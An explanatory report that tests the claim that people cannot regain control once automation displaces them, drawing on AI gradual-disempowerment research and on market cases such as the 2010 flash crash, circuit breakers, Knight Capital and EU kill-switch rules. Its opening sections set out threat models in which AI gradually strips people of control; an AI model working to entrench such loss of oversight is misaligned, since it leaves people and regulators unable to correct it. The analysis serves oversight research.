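# How regulators have restored human control after automation failures

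## Why might human control be impossible to regain once it is given up?

Automation is the use of machines or software to do work that people used to do, and much of that work now consists of making decisions. Software trades shares, moves the control surfaces of airliners, works out whether someone on benefits owes the state money, and drives taxis. A human check is a point at which a person can stop, decide, review or approve what such a system does. Firms and governments often remove human checks when they automate a task, or never build them in, and sometimes an authority later orders them to add one. Such an order is a reinstatement, whether or not the check existed before.

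One argument about artificial intelligence (AI) holds that competition will push firms and states to hand more and more decisions to AI, and that people will then be unable to take those decisions back. The second claim, that people cannot regain control they gave up under competition, is the irreversibility premise. Nobody can test it directly on AI systems that do not exist yet, but the results of regulators' attempts to restore human control over simpler machines are at least some evidence. Those attempts involved US stock markets after 2010, the Boeing 737 MAX, Australia's Robodebt scheme, the Dutch benefits and fraud-detection systems, and driverless cars.

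### The displacement argument

The argument has four steps:

1. An automated system does some task faster, more cheaply or better than people can.
2. A firm or state that keeps people in the process loses ground to rivals that do not.
3. So firms and states take people out, or they fail and make room for others that have.
4. Afterwards nobody can put people back.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give a detailed version of this argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*, and it doesn't depend on a machine seizing power. They expect AI systems to become better and faster than managers at choosing investments, running supply chains and allocating resources. A firm can also copy a trained system for the price of the computing, whereas a human expert takes years to train. A company that insists on strict human oversight would then be at a disadvantage, possibly a fatal one. States also compete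 with each other, so the same reasoning applies to defence, economic planning and diplomacy.

AI could replace people gradually. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, suggests that workers will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI systems acting alone. If those teams outcompete other workers by being more efficient, but their work reflects human values less and less, important work could drift away from what people care about even while a person is still formally doing it.

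The first three steps explain why people would give up control, but the fourth step, that they could not regain it, needs separate support. A rule that binds every competitor equally removes the advantage that led people to give up control. For example, when a stock exchange halts trading, it halts trading for everybody, so no firm there falls behind its competitors by stopping.

### Why the way back might close

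Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments treat people tolerably partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials. That need gives people leverage, since workers can strike and soldiers can refuse orders. If machines do the work, people lose that leverage and the power they keep is mostly formal. They can still vote, but a government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to care how they vote. The closest existing case Kulveit and colleagues offer is the rentier state, a country whose government is funded by oil revenue or something similar and so depends less on its citizens.

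People who wanted control back would therefore have to win it through institutions that no longer needed them. They also couldn't count on one institution to correct another, because firms that profit from replacing people can spend the money on influencing politics and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues write that the challenge may "subvert our traditional mechanisms for course-correction", by which they mean this whole social process rather than a scheming AI that blocks its own correction. They also describe a more ordinary mechanism, the loss of skill. Once people expect a machine to take over a task, they and their employers stop paying for training in it, so expertise starts to decline before the machine arrives.

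Kulveit and colleagues consider laws that require human oversight of critical decisions, but they doubt such laws would last. These laws give up some of the value of automation, and the more they give up, the more a firm gains by getting around them. The laws also apply only within a country's borders. If some countries keep people in charge and forgo that value, the most powerful economies may end up being the ones where people have the least say. This is the researchers' answer to the point about stock exchanges. An exchange can bind all its traders with one rule, but a country cannot bind another country's army that way. Limits on AI's influence would therefore "likely serve mostly as stopgaps", though perhaps important ones while people look for a more lasting solution. Kulveit and colleagues also believe that people can still intervene now. They support their other claims mostly by reasoning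 about incentives, with some historical analogies.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper on AI and national security, reaches a similar conclusion by arguing that dependence on AI feeds itself, because each gain in efficiency makes more AI necessary just to keep pace. The paper calls the result "irreversible entanglement", in which nobody can remove AI from essential infrastructure and markets without risking collapse, and people have lost the skills to run them themselves. People could still switch the AI off, but the harm from doing so keeps growing. Giving up automated systems is even harder for armies, since a force that did so would be no match for one that had kept them.

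Hendrycks and colleagues draw a comparison with power grids, which no society can shut off without immense harm. The comparison illustrates dependence well but lost control less well, because engineers and regulators still run the grid and change its rules. Something more has to happen before people lose control of a system they depend on, and the loss of skills is probably the best candidate in their paper.

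Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, models that loss as having a threshold. Institutions in the model have some capacity for human judgment, *C*, which shrinks as they bypass people in favour of faster automated processes. Below a critical level, rebuilding *C* requires money that would earn more elsewhere, so an institution that follows its normal incentives will not rebuild it. In Sahoo's simulations, capacity falls to the critical level within 15 to 20 years without safeguards, and within 25 to 35 years if people can contest decisions and high-impact problems get a guaranteed share of attention. These figures come from the model's assumptions, not from any observed institution, so they show that the idea is internally consistent but not that it is true.

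*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, October 2026), an analysis of the ways AI could lead to catastrophe, sets a demanding standard for permanent disempowerment. People must have lost meaningful influence, and realistic means of restoring it must be permanently absent. Dependence or a temporary handover of decisions is not enough. The paper distinguishes *H*, how much effective influence people have at a given time on a scale from 0 to 1, from *Q*, the probability that they keep or regain their influence given that some hazardous process is under way. The probability of permanent loss is therefore 1 − *Q*. The paper assigns no numbers to either, but the distinction is still useful because a society could have a low *H* and a high *Q*. Evidence that people have little control at one time, or have failed to recover it by a particular date, does not establish whether they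 could recover it.

### What counts as control

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. In this account, control exists at different levels, and people can lose it at a lower level while keeping it at a higher one. A taxi passenger, for example, controls the destination but not the steering. Restoring human control therefore requires choosing the level at which a person will act, and there are four broad kinds of check to choose from.

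| Human check | Everyday example | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping a system | A shop worker presses the emergency button on an escalator | The system keeps running |
| Deciding a case | A bank officer must sign a loan before the bank pays it out | The bank pays nothing |
| Reviewing a decision afterwards | An official hears a driver's appeal against an automatic parking fine | The fine stands |
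| Approving a design beforehand | An inspector passes a new lift before anyone rides in it | The lift stays shut |

What happens when the person does nothing matters a great deal. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) compare a person whose approval the process needs to a gate, and a person who can only interrupt it to a switch. A process with a gate waits for approval, while one with a switch goes ahead unless somebody notices the trouble in time and acts. Nobody can do that with emergency braking in a car, because the brakes work too fast for a human to correct them. A person can still set the brakes' sensitivity in advance and revise it later based on how they behaved. By the time anyone reviews a decision afterwards, the harm may already have happened. In Baum and Laux's scheme, such review mainly changes how the system treats future cases, though an appeal like the driver's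 can also undo the decision itself.

Any of these checks can exist only on paper. Nominal control is the formal power to intervene, while effective control also requires the time, information, skill and incentive to use that power. Baum and Laux give the example of a person who must click "approve" before any decision takes effect but does so without real judgment. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that poor design can create an illusion of human control, in which a person is responsible for preventing harm but has no means of preventing it. Sterz and colleagues, whose definition appears in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), consider an overseer effective only if that person can influence the system, knows enough about the situation, controls their own attention and intends to do the job.

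The European Union's AI Act tries to make human control effective. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, companies must supply high-risk AI systems in a way that lets overseers understand the systems' limits, interpret their output, override them and stop them safely.

Even a person with time and authority may go along with the machine. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, is much older than today's AI. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) note in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that it is well documented in aviation. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it leads people both to miss problems that a system fails to flag and to follow wrong advice. Its strength appears to vary with the task, the interface and whether people have to answer for the result, so an authority that designs a human check has at least some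 influence over it. The AI Act mentions the bias by name but, as Laux and Ruschemeier point out, only obliges suppliers to help overseers stay aware of it, while the bias arises inside the organisation that uses the system.

A person who stops an automated system also needs a fallback, which is a working way to do the task without it, such as the paper forms and trained clerks that let a hospital keep admitting patients when its computers are down. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that an organisation without a fallback may have both the legal authority and the physical access to switch a system off and still find it very hard to do so. Fallbacks can also decay, because people forget how to do what they no longer practise. Baum and Laux cite Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the "ironies of automation" for the related problem that automation often makes the human part of a job more demanding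 while giving the person less practice at it.

### Three versions of the premise

People who doubt that control can come back may mean rather different things by it, and evidence against one version can leave another untouched.

The unqualified claim is that people never regain control once they give it up. One clear case would refute it, provided that competition had driven people out and that they regained effective control rather than just a new written rule. Welfare agencies offer limited evidence because a benefits office may be under heavy pressure to save money, but it doesn't lose customers to a faster one. Kulveit and colleagues make a weaker claim, since they think people can still intervene.

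The relapse version, in which authorities restore human checks but the checks do not last, is closer to the intended meaning of "stopgaps". The evidence against it would be a check that stayed in force and effective for years while firms still had money to gain from its removal. If firms are more tempted to get round a rule the more it costs them, then the survival of an expensive check is much stronger evidence than the survival of a cheap one, which proves little. Exemptions, quiet loosening of the rules, and reviewers who keep their jobs but no longer have time to read the files would all be evidence for relapse. How many years is long enough is a matter of judgment, since a rule that has lasted five years can still be removed in the sixth.

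On the threshold version, people can restore control only up to some level of dependence. Sahoo's model has this form, and irreversible entanglement seems to as well. Success in an easy case provides almost no evidence about this version. Evidence against it would have to come from a system people already depended on heavily, where they regained control after the fallback had gone and the old skills had lapsed. Even that might not apply to the loss Kulveit and colleagues describe, which covers a whole society, because a single industry still has human regulators, courts and voters outside it.

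The threshold version is also the hardest to refute, because its defender can answer any case of restored control by placing the threshold a little higher. A fair test would require agreeing beforehand on a measure of dependence, such as whether a fallback exists, how many staff can still do the task by hand, or what a day's stoppage would cost. By the standard that Sienicki and Sienicki set, an authority's failed attempt to restore control does not show that the threshold has been crossed, unless someone can also explain why every realistic route to regaining control would stay closed.

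## What did the circuit breakers brought in after the 2010 flash crash restore?

Human control should be easier to restore in share trading than in most activities, because a stock exchange can bind all its traders with one rule. US regulators had good reason to try after the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when share prices collapsed and recovered in little more than half an hour. Their main response was a set of circuit breakers, rules that halt trading or limit prices after a large move.

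### Thirty-six minutes on 6 May 2010

The flash crash began in the E-mini S&P 500 future, a contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies. In 2010 one contract was worth roughly $50,000. Investors use E-minis to bet on the whole stock market or to insure themselves against a fall in it. E-minis trade only on an electronic platform run by the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), where no firm had a duty to keep buying when everybody else wanted to sell.

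The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates shares, investigated the crash. Their joint report is quoted in *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues. It says that at 2:32 p.m. Eastern Time, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it already owned. The company left the selling to an algorithm programmed to target 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

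A human trader would probably have slowed down on seeing the price drop, but this algorithm responded only to volume. It aimed to sell about 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute. Volume can be high because people are panicking, so the algorithm could sell fastest when the market was least able to absorb the sales.

High-frequency traders, who use computers to buy and sell within fractions of a second and rarely hold anything for long, were among the first buyers, but by about 2:41 they were selling too. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, nearly half of all volume, while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings, according to the joint report. They were mostly trading the same contracts back and forth among themselves, and the algorithm counted those trades as volume.

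By 2:45:28 the algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts. The remaining buy orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. At that moment an automatic CME safeguard called Stop Logic halted E-mini trading for five seconds. Many investors leave stop orders, which are instructions to sell if the price falls to a certain level, so one investor's sale can set off the next. Stop Logic pauses trading when such a cascade would move the E-mini by more than six index points, according to Kirilenko and colleagues. Traders can still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but no trades go through until an auction sets a new starting price. When trading resumed at 2:45:33, the price steadied and then began to rise.

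Trading in individual shares was still getting worse. Some traders had bought cheap E-minis and sold the matching shares, which spread the selling to the stock market. Many firms had then stopped trading. For some shares, the only prices left were stub quotes, offers such as one cent or $100,000 that dealers posted to meet a duty to quote and never expected anyone to accept. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture, which had been worth about $40, sold for a cent. Between 2:40 and 3:00, investors made more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. By 3:08 the E-mini had almost recovered. The exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades after the market closed.

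### The dispute over causes

In *Crash Cart* (2010), CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton said there was "no one culprit". Markets were already nervous about bad economic news from Europe, and buyers were becoming scarce before the big sale began. The joint report still gave that sale a central role, and much of the later argument has been about whether it should have.

Kirilenko and colleagues studied high-frequency traders, using records that identified the account behind every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May. They measured how these traders' holdings moved with prices, second by second, and found the same relationship during the crash as on the three previous days. Slower firms whose business was also buying and reselling within the day changed their behaviour. The two groups together never held more than 6,000 contracts net, so they couldn't have absorbed a sale of 75,000. Slides presenting *The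 Flash Crash* state that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash.

That doesn't entirely clear them, because according to the same slides these firms took more liquidity than they provided, meaning they accepted other people's offers more often than they left offers open for others. Taking liquidity could make things worse when buyers are scarce, even if it does no harm on a normal day. The study also doesn't independently confirm the joint report, because the regulators based part of their account on an early version of the study.

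Other researchers have questioned the role of the big sale. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the seller never submitted orders that would trade immediately. Menkveld and Yueshen, whose work Kirilenko and colleagues summarise, found that about half of the seller's orders were of that kind. Menkveld and Yueshen also argued that the usual link between E-mini prices and the prices of a large fund tracking the same index may have broken down.

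In April 2015, US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London, with manipulating the E-mini market. They accused him of spoofing, which means placing orders with the intent to cancel them, to mislead other traders about supply and demand. On the day of the crash, his program kept sell orders worth up to about $200 million slightly above the market price and moved them with the price to avoid being filled. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016, and in 2020 a judge sentenced him to time served and a year of home detention.

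The plea establishes that Sarao manipulated the market, but not how much he contributed to the crash. He had switched the program off by about 2:40, before the steepest part of the fall, and he had used similar tactics on many days without a crash. The CFTC claimed only that he helped create the order imbalance that was one of the conditions for the crash.

Regulators could act before settling what caused the crash, because a limit on how far a price can move works the same way whether the cause is a careless algorithm, a spoofer or a typing error.

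### From single-stock pauses to price bands

The United States had introduced circuit breakers for the whole market after the crash of October 1987. They weren't triggered on 6 May because the lowest threshold was a 10% fall in the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, and the Dow fell by a little over 9%. Even a 10% fall would not have stopped trading, because the market plunged after 2:30 p.m., when that threshold no longer applied.

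Individual exchanges had their own safeguards, but an exchange that gave people more time risked losing trades to exchanges that did not, which is the displacement argument on a small scale. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) briefly switched a share from automatic to slower, partly manual trading if its price moved too sharply. On 6 May it did so for many shares, while other exchanges continued at full speed and traders could send their orders there. CME Group (2010) responded to the joint report by urging regulators to require the same price limits on all markets for shares and share-based futures, along with short pauses like its own.

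The SEC approved the first common rule on 10 June 2010, five weeks after the crash. If the price of a share in the S&P 500 moved by 10% within five minutes, all exchanges had to stop trading it for five minutes. The SEC later extended the rule to other shares. Its obvious weakness was that a trade had to take place at a bad price before the pause began. The first pause, on 16 June, came after mistaken trades briefly doubled the price of Washington Post Company shares.

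A better rule would prevent the bad trade. An advisory committee to the two regulators supported this approach in recommendations dated 18 February 2011, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. In April 2011, the exchanges filed a joint plan known as Limit Up-Limit Down. The SEC approved it as a pilot on 31 May 2012, trading under it began in April 2013, and the SEC made it permanent on 11 April 2019.

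The plan gives each share a lower and an upper price band and does not allow trades outside them. The LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) sets out the formula:

Price band = reference price ± (reference price × percentage parameter)

The reference price is normally the average price of trades over the previous five minutes, but it changes only if the new average differs from the current reference price by at least 1%. The percentage parameter is 5% for most large companies' shares and 10% for most others, and it is higher for low-priced shares. For some shares, the parameter doubles in the last 25 minutes of the trading day.

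For a large company's share with a reference price of $25, the 5% bands are $23.75 and $26.25. Suppose heavy selling pushes the lowest asking price down to $23.75. The share then enters a limit state for 15 seconds. If somebody buys the shares on offer or the seller withdraws, normal trading continues. Otherwise the exchange that lists the share must pause trading in it for five minutes. The same happens in reverse if the highest bid reaches $26.25. A one-cent sale of Accenture would be impossible under these rules, although a share can still fall a long way in several steps.

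In 2025 the committee counted 97,195 limit states and 10,763 pauses, up 29% and 22% from the year before. About one limit state in nine led to a pause, so most ended within 15 seconds, before a person could have found out what was wrong. The committee, which consists of the exchanges and the industry's self-regulator, was judging its own system when it saw no need to recalibrate the bands.

The rule also interrupts very little trading. There were about 43 pauses a day on average across nearly 10,800 securities, and at five minutes each they took up roughly one minute in every 20,000 of scheduled trading time. The plan's survival since 2013 is only weak evidence against the relapse version of the irreversibility premise, because no firm has much to gain from removing a rule that so rarely interferes with it and also binds its rivals.

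### Halting the whole market

On the same day in 2012 the SEC also approved new market-wide thresholds. They use the S&P 500 instead of the narrower Dow and measure its fall from the previous day's close.

| Fall in the S&P 500 | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 15-minute halt | Trading continues |
| 13% | 15-minute halt | Trading continues |
| 20% | Trading ends for the day | Trading ends for the day |

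These breakers first tripped in March 2020, when investors realised how much damage the coronavirus pandemic would do. The S&P 500 fell by 7% on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March, and each time trading in all US shares stopped for 15 minutes. The fall never reached 13%, though the index closed down 12% on 16 March.

A working group set up by the exchanges concluded in 2021 that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm. On three of the four days, the index still closed below the level at which trading had stopped. That doesn't mean the halts failed. A halt can give buyers time to arrive when they are missing for a few seconds, as in 2010, but it can't undo the effect of real bad news on what shares are worth.

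### Do halts calm a market?

The CME's five-second pause is probably the best evidence for halts. CFTC staff found that the gap between buying and selling prices, which had widened during the crash, quickly returned to normal afterwards, according to the futures industry association FIA. The selling algorithm kept running after the pause and sold its remaining 40,000 contracts by about 2:51, while prices were rising. So the pause probably helped by letting buyers come back, although nobody can know what would have happened without it.

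The results on 24 August 2015 were much less encouraging. After a steep fall in Chinese shares overnight, US markets opened with a rush of selling, and Limit Up-Limit Down paused trading 1,278 times in 471 securities, about 30 times the average daily number of pauses in 2025. Most of the pauses hit exchange-traded funds, which are baskets of shares that trade like a single share. SEC staff described the day in a research note, *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015*.

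Such a fund normally stays close to the value of its basket because trading firms buy it when it is cheap and sell the shares inside it. That morning, many of those shares had not opened yet or were halted, so the firms could not tell what a fund was worth and stopped buying. Halts that made sense for individual shares had made it harder to price the funds that held them. Some funds fell much further than their shares. When trading in a fund resumed, buyers were often still missing, so its price hit a band again and trading paused again.

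The exchanges and the SEC then changed the rules so that a paused security stays closed until its listing exchange can reopen it properly. The exchange can extend the pause if buy and sell orders are still badly out of balance. They also changed how the first price bands of the day are set, so that unrealistic opening quotes could no longer distort them.

Economists have a more general worry, called the magnet effect. Traders who expect a halt may hurry to sell before it locks them in, and so trigger it. Subrahmanyam set out the idea in a theoretical paper in 1994, and Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing developed it further in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024). In their model, investors who have borrowed to buy shares can't safely hold them through a closure, so they sell as the price nears the threshold. The price falls, becomes more volatile, and is more likely to reach the threshold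 than it would be without a circuit breaker.

China's circuit breakers appeared to encourage selling in January 2016. The new system halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The market hit both thresholds on 4 January, the system's first day. It hit both again on 7 January, reaching the second about a minute after trading resumed, and regulators suspended the system that evening. The market might have fallen anyway, but the small gap between the thresholds gave people a strong reason to sell quickly, before trading closed.

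The most relevant US evidence is *How Effective Are Trading Pauses?* (Hautsch and Horvath, 2019), which used Nasdaq order records to compare shares that the post-2010 pauses covered with shares they didn't. Traders behaved differently when a pause was near. The pauses gave traders a chance to think again. They tended to interrupt a price trend, and they helped prices reflect information better, but afterwards shares were more volatile and the gap between buying and selling prices was wider.

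The evidence that price bands protect against absurd trades is much stronger than the evidence that halts calm people. The danger of a magnet effect is probably smaller for a five-minute pause in one share than for a closure of the whole market, since being locked in for five minutes does most investors little harm.

### Time without a decision

The circuit breakers give people time to respond when a share falls too fast, but nobody at the exchange decides to stop trading. Software compares the price with a band, waits 15 seconds and stops trading. During a five-minute pause, a fund manager can look for news, cancel orders or switch off a faulty program. Nobody has to do any of this, and trading can resume without anyone having found out what went wrong. The pause is not a gate in Baum and Laux's sense, because nobody has to approve the restart.

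Soon after the crash, in his statement on the preliminary CFTC-SEC staff findings, Chilton called for "deep breath mechanisms" that would give markets time to restore order. The phrase describes the circuit breakers well, and a pause of this kind doesn't require a person to decide anything. The five-second pause that seems to have helped on 6 May was too short for anybody to investigate, and some of the returning buyers may well have been algorithms.

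Stock markets used to rely much more on human judgment. On the old NYSE floor, each share had a specialist, a dealer with a duty to keep trading in it orderly, who could slow trading while looking for buyers and could halt it with an official's approval. Electronic trading replaced most of that work, and the reforms did not bring it back. They also reduced officials' discretion over which trades to cancel. After the crash, officials had chosen 60% as the cut-off, so an investor who had sold at 59% below the earlier price got nothing back. In September 2010 the SEC approved fixed criteria for cancelling mistaken trades.

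Limit Up-Limit Down still leaves the listing exchange some discretion. A share is in a straddle state when, for example, the highest price buyers offer is below the lower band but the lowest price sellers ask is still inside the bands. The exchange may then pause trading but does not have to. There were 1,038,459 straddle states in 2025. Exchanges paused trading in at most about 1% of them, a figure that assumes every pause that year came from a straddle state.

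People did regain control over the design of the circuit breakers. Exchanges and the SEC choose in advance the width of the bands, the length of the pauses and the shares that the rules cover, and they revised these choices after the system performed badly in August 2015. The common rules also address the competitive pressure that the NYSE faced in 2010, because a trader can no longer escape a pause by going to another exchange.

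Limit Up-Limit Down protects the market from firms' algorithms but does not give anyone authority over a particular algorithm. The fund company's program could have continued selling after every pause. The controls that brokers apply to their own and their clients' orders act more directly on the algorithms. These controls received more attention after a software fault nearly destroyed Knight Capital in 2012.

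### A different bargain at night

Limit Up-Limit Down bands apply only from 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m. For years, investors have been able to trade US shares at night through brokers and private trading venues rather than the main exchanges. ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026) reports that overnight trading grew from 0.1% of total trading in 2021 to 0.8% in the second quarter of 2026. The exchanges decided to compete for this business, mainly to serve investors overseas.

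They proposed price bands for the new session, and the SEC approved them on 5 August 2026. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) describes a looser system than the daytime one. The bands apply from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m. and stay fixed all night. They are based on two prices, the official closing price and the last ordinary trade as of 7:45 p.m., to account for news released after the close. The lower band is 20% below the lower of the two prices, and the upper band is 20% above the higher.

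If a share closes at $25 and last trades at $26 in the evening, its overnight bands are $20 (20% below the close) and $31.20 (20% above the last trade). In the daytime example, the bands for a $25 share were only $2.50 apart. If the share closed at $1 or more, each overnight band must also be at least $3 from the price it is calculated from. A $10 share can therefore fall 30%, to $7, and a $2 share effectively has no lower limit.

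The biggest difference is that trading does not pause automatically at night when a price reaches a band. It can continue inside the bands until staff at the listing exchange decide to halt it. They may do so if, for example, orders keep arriving outside the bands. The share then stays closed for the rest of the overnight session. The SEC reasons that it can resume trading later, when there are likely to be more buyers and sellers.

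This puts a person back in the decision, but it also makes it easier for trading to continue without that person's involvement. If nobody acts during the day, a share stuck at its band stops trading after 15 seconds, whereas at night it can go on trading at a price 20% away from the evening's. In Baum and Laux's terms, the exchange's staff have a switch rather than a gate. The order gives them clear authority, but their effective control will depend on how closely they watch thousands of shares in the middle of the night and whether they are willing to close a share for hours when the evidence is unclear.

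There are reasons to accept the looser rule for now. Overnight prices jump more because few people are trading, so a narrow band with automatic pauses might constantly halt shares needlessly. Private venues that operate at night already used fixed 20% bands, and the new rule requires them at every venue open in those hours. The exchanges have promised to collect evidence and propose a permanent system. A magnet effect could be stronger at night, because a halt can last for hours, or weaker, because traders can't predict exactly when staff will call one.

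The new sessions opened on schedule at 9 p.m. on Sunday 6 December 2026. *US exchanges launch 23/5 trading in significant shift for markets* (Randall, 2026) reports that five exchange groups took part and accept only limit orders, in which a trader sets the worst price they will take. It also cites data showing that the overnight gap between buying and selling prices for S&P 500 shares is about three times as wide as usual.

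According to the SEC's order, the bands were expected to begin the same night. Two days earlier, an NYSE executive confirmed that the exchange's overnight session would have 20% limits (EconoTimes, *NYSE plans overnight stock trading with 20% price limits*, 2026). The bands very likely started with the session, but this isn't directly confirmed because Randall's account of the launch doesn't mention them.

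Exchanges are now open for 23 hours on a full trading day, but neither set of bands applies from 4 a.m. to 9:30 a.m. or from 4 p.m. to 8 p.m. Companies often publish their results in those hours, and the exchanges ended the overnight bands at 4 a.m. so that prices could respond freely to that news.

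## Do kill switches put people in charge of trading algorithms?

Stopping one firm's faulty program, which a circuit breaker can't do, requires acting on the orders it sends. Software can filter those orders before they reach an exchange, or a person can use a kill switch to cancel a trader's open orders and block new ones. After 2010, the main US rule for shares relied on filters, while European rules required both filters and kill switches.

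### The end of naked access

Brokers have direct access to stock exchanges, and by 2010 many let large customers, such as hedge funds, send orders under the broker's identification code. Some of these orders bypassed the broker's systems and nobody checked them first, an arrangement traders called "naked" access. The broker was legally responsible for the trades but might not know about them or be able to stop them. Some brokers relied on a customer's assurance that it had its own controls.

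Naked access fits the displacement argument well. Checks take time, so orders that went through a broker's filters could reach the exchange later than a rival's unfiltered orders. The SEC (2010) accepted that direct access made trading faster and cheaper, but it calculated how quickly a fault could grow. If a faulty program sent 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20, and people took two minutes to notice, it would have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

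The SEC had proposed a remedy in January 2010, before the flash crash, and adopted it that November as the Market Access Rule. Most of the rule applied from July 2011. A broker must have controls reasonably designed to stop the following orders before they reach an exchange:

- orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a credit or capital limit set in advance
- orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size, or because they duplicate other orders
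- orders that would break trading rules, or that involve securities the customer may not trade
- orders from people without permission to use the system

The broker must keep these controls under its "direct and exclusive control", although it can hand some of them to a customer that is also a registered broker. The broker must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply with the rule.

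The Market Access Rule banned naked access, in which clients' orders reached the market without passing through their broker's checks, for every broker at once. This is weak evidence against the unqualified irreversibility premise. Nobody looks at individual orders under the rule. People set the limits and take responsibility for them, and software applies them. The delay from these checks probably costs fast traders very little.

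### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its order router, a program called SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to exchanges. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the SEC order that settled the case against the firm, describes how the router failed.

In 2003 Knight stopped using a feature of the router called Power Peg, but left its code on the servers. A counter was supposed to stop Power Peg from sending orders once it had bought or sold everything the customer wanted. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the router and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.

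In July 2012 Knight prepared new code for a NYSE programme for small investors that would start on 1 August. The new code reused the flag that had once turned on Power Peg. Knight intended to delete Power Peg from every server, which would have made the reuse harmless, but a technician missed one of the eight servers when installing the new code. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check.

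At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began emailing staff about an error, "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

When the market opened, seven servers worked correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg without its counter, so it kept sending orders for customers who already had their shares. Senior staff saw a large position building up but couldn't quickly tell where it came from, because it was in an account that collected stray trades from several sources. The technology team looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven working servers, which then started running Power Peg too.

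Knight took about 45 minutes to stop the orders. By then the router had turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% and Knight accounted for over half of the trading. The firm lost more than $460 million and merged with another trading company within a year. In October 2013 it agreed to pay a $12 million penalty, without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) said this was its first enforcement action under the Market Access Rule.

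### Why the rule did not stop it

The Market Access Rule had been in force for more than a year, and the SEC found that Knight had been breaking it the whole time. Knight checked orders entering the router but had no adequate check on those leaving it, such as a comparison of the two. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but nothing blocked orders when the account exceeded it. Knight's main risk monitor depended entirely on a person watching a screen. It gave no automatic alerts, did not show the limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy. Yet one of Knight's trading groups already had software that shut down certain strategies when they broke their profit-and-loss limits.

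Each broker assessed its own compliance, and Knight did this badly. Its staff mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011 Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million because a trading desk mistakenly used test data in the live market. It fixed that problem but didn't look for similar weaknesses elsewhere. Because of a drafting error that the chief executive did not notice, his 2012 certificate stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, not that its controls complied.

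Knight's staff had only nominal control of the router that morning. They could presumably have disconnected it, but no procedure told them when to do so, and they tried to repair it while it was running. A kill switch might have saved Knight a lot of money, but only if it blocked new orders. Cancelling open orders would have done much less, because so many of Knight's orders had already been filled. The SEC thought that having a second person confirm the installation, a much simpler human check, could have prevented the episode.

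### What European firms must be able to switch off

MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial markets, has applied since January 2018. Its detailed rules for firms that trade by algorithm, known as RTS 6, are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), and the UK kept its own version after leaving the EU. A firm must have "kill functionality", the ability to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every exchange it uses. Its compliance staff must at all times either have access to it or be able to contact someone who does.

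Several of the other requirements match Knight's failures closely.

| What went wrong at Knight | What RTS 6 requires |
|---|---|
| Nobody checked the installation | A designated person reviews any material change beforehand |
| The router repeated orders without limit | The system disables itself after a set number of repeated executions |
| Warnings arrived as emails that staff did not read | Monitoring systems produce alerts within five seconds |
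| Staff could not tell where the position came from | The firm can trace every order to an algorithm and to a trader, desk or client |
| No procedure covered disconnecting the router | The firm has a policy for using the kill switch and arrangements for shutting down algorithms, and tests them every year |

The limit on repeated executions may do more for human control than the kill switch does. A kill switch is also a switch in Baum and Laux's sense, because the program keeps trading until somebody notices a problem and stops it. When the limit is reached, the system disables itself and a designated member of staff has to turn it back on, which makes that person a gate.

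The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires exchanges in Europe to have their own kill switch. They must be able to cancel a member's orders if the member asks and can't do it itself, if the orders are erroneous duplicates, or if the exchange or a regulator has suspended the member from trading. This gives someone outside the firm authority over its algorithm's orders.

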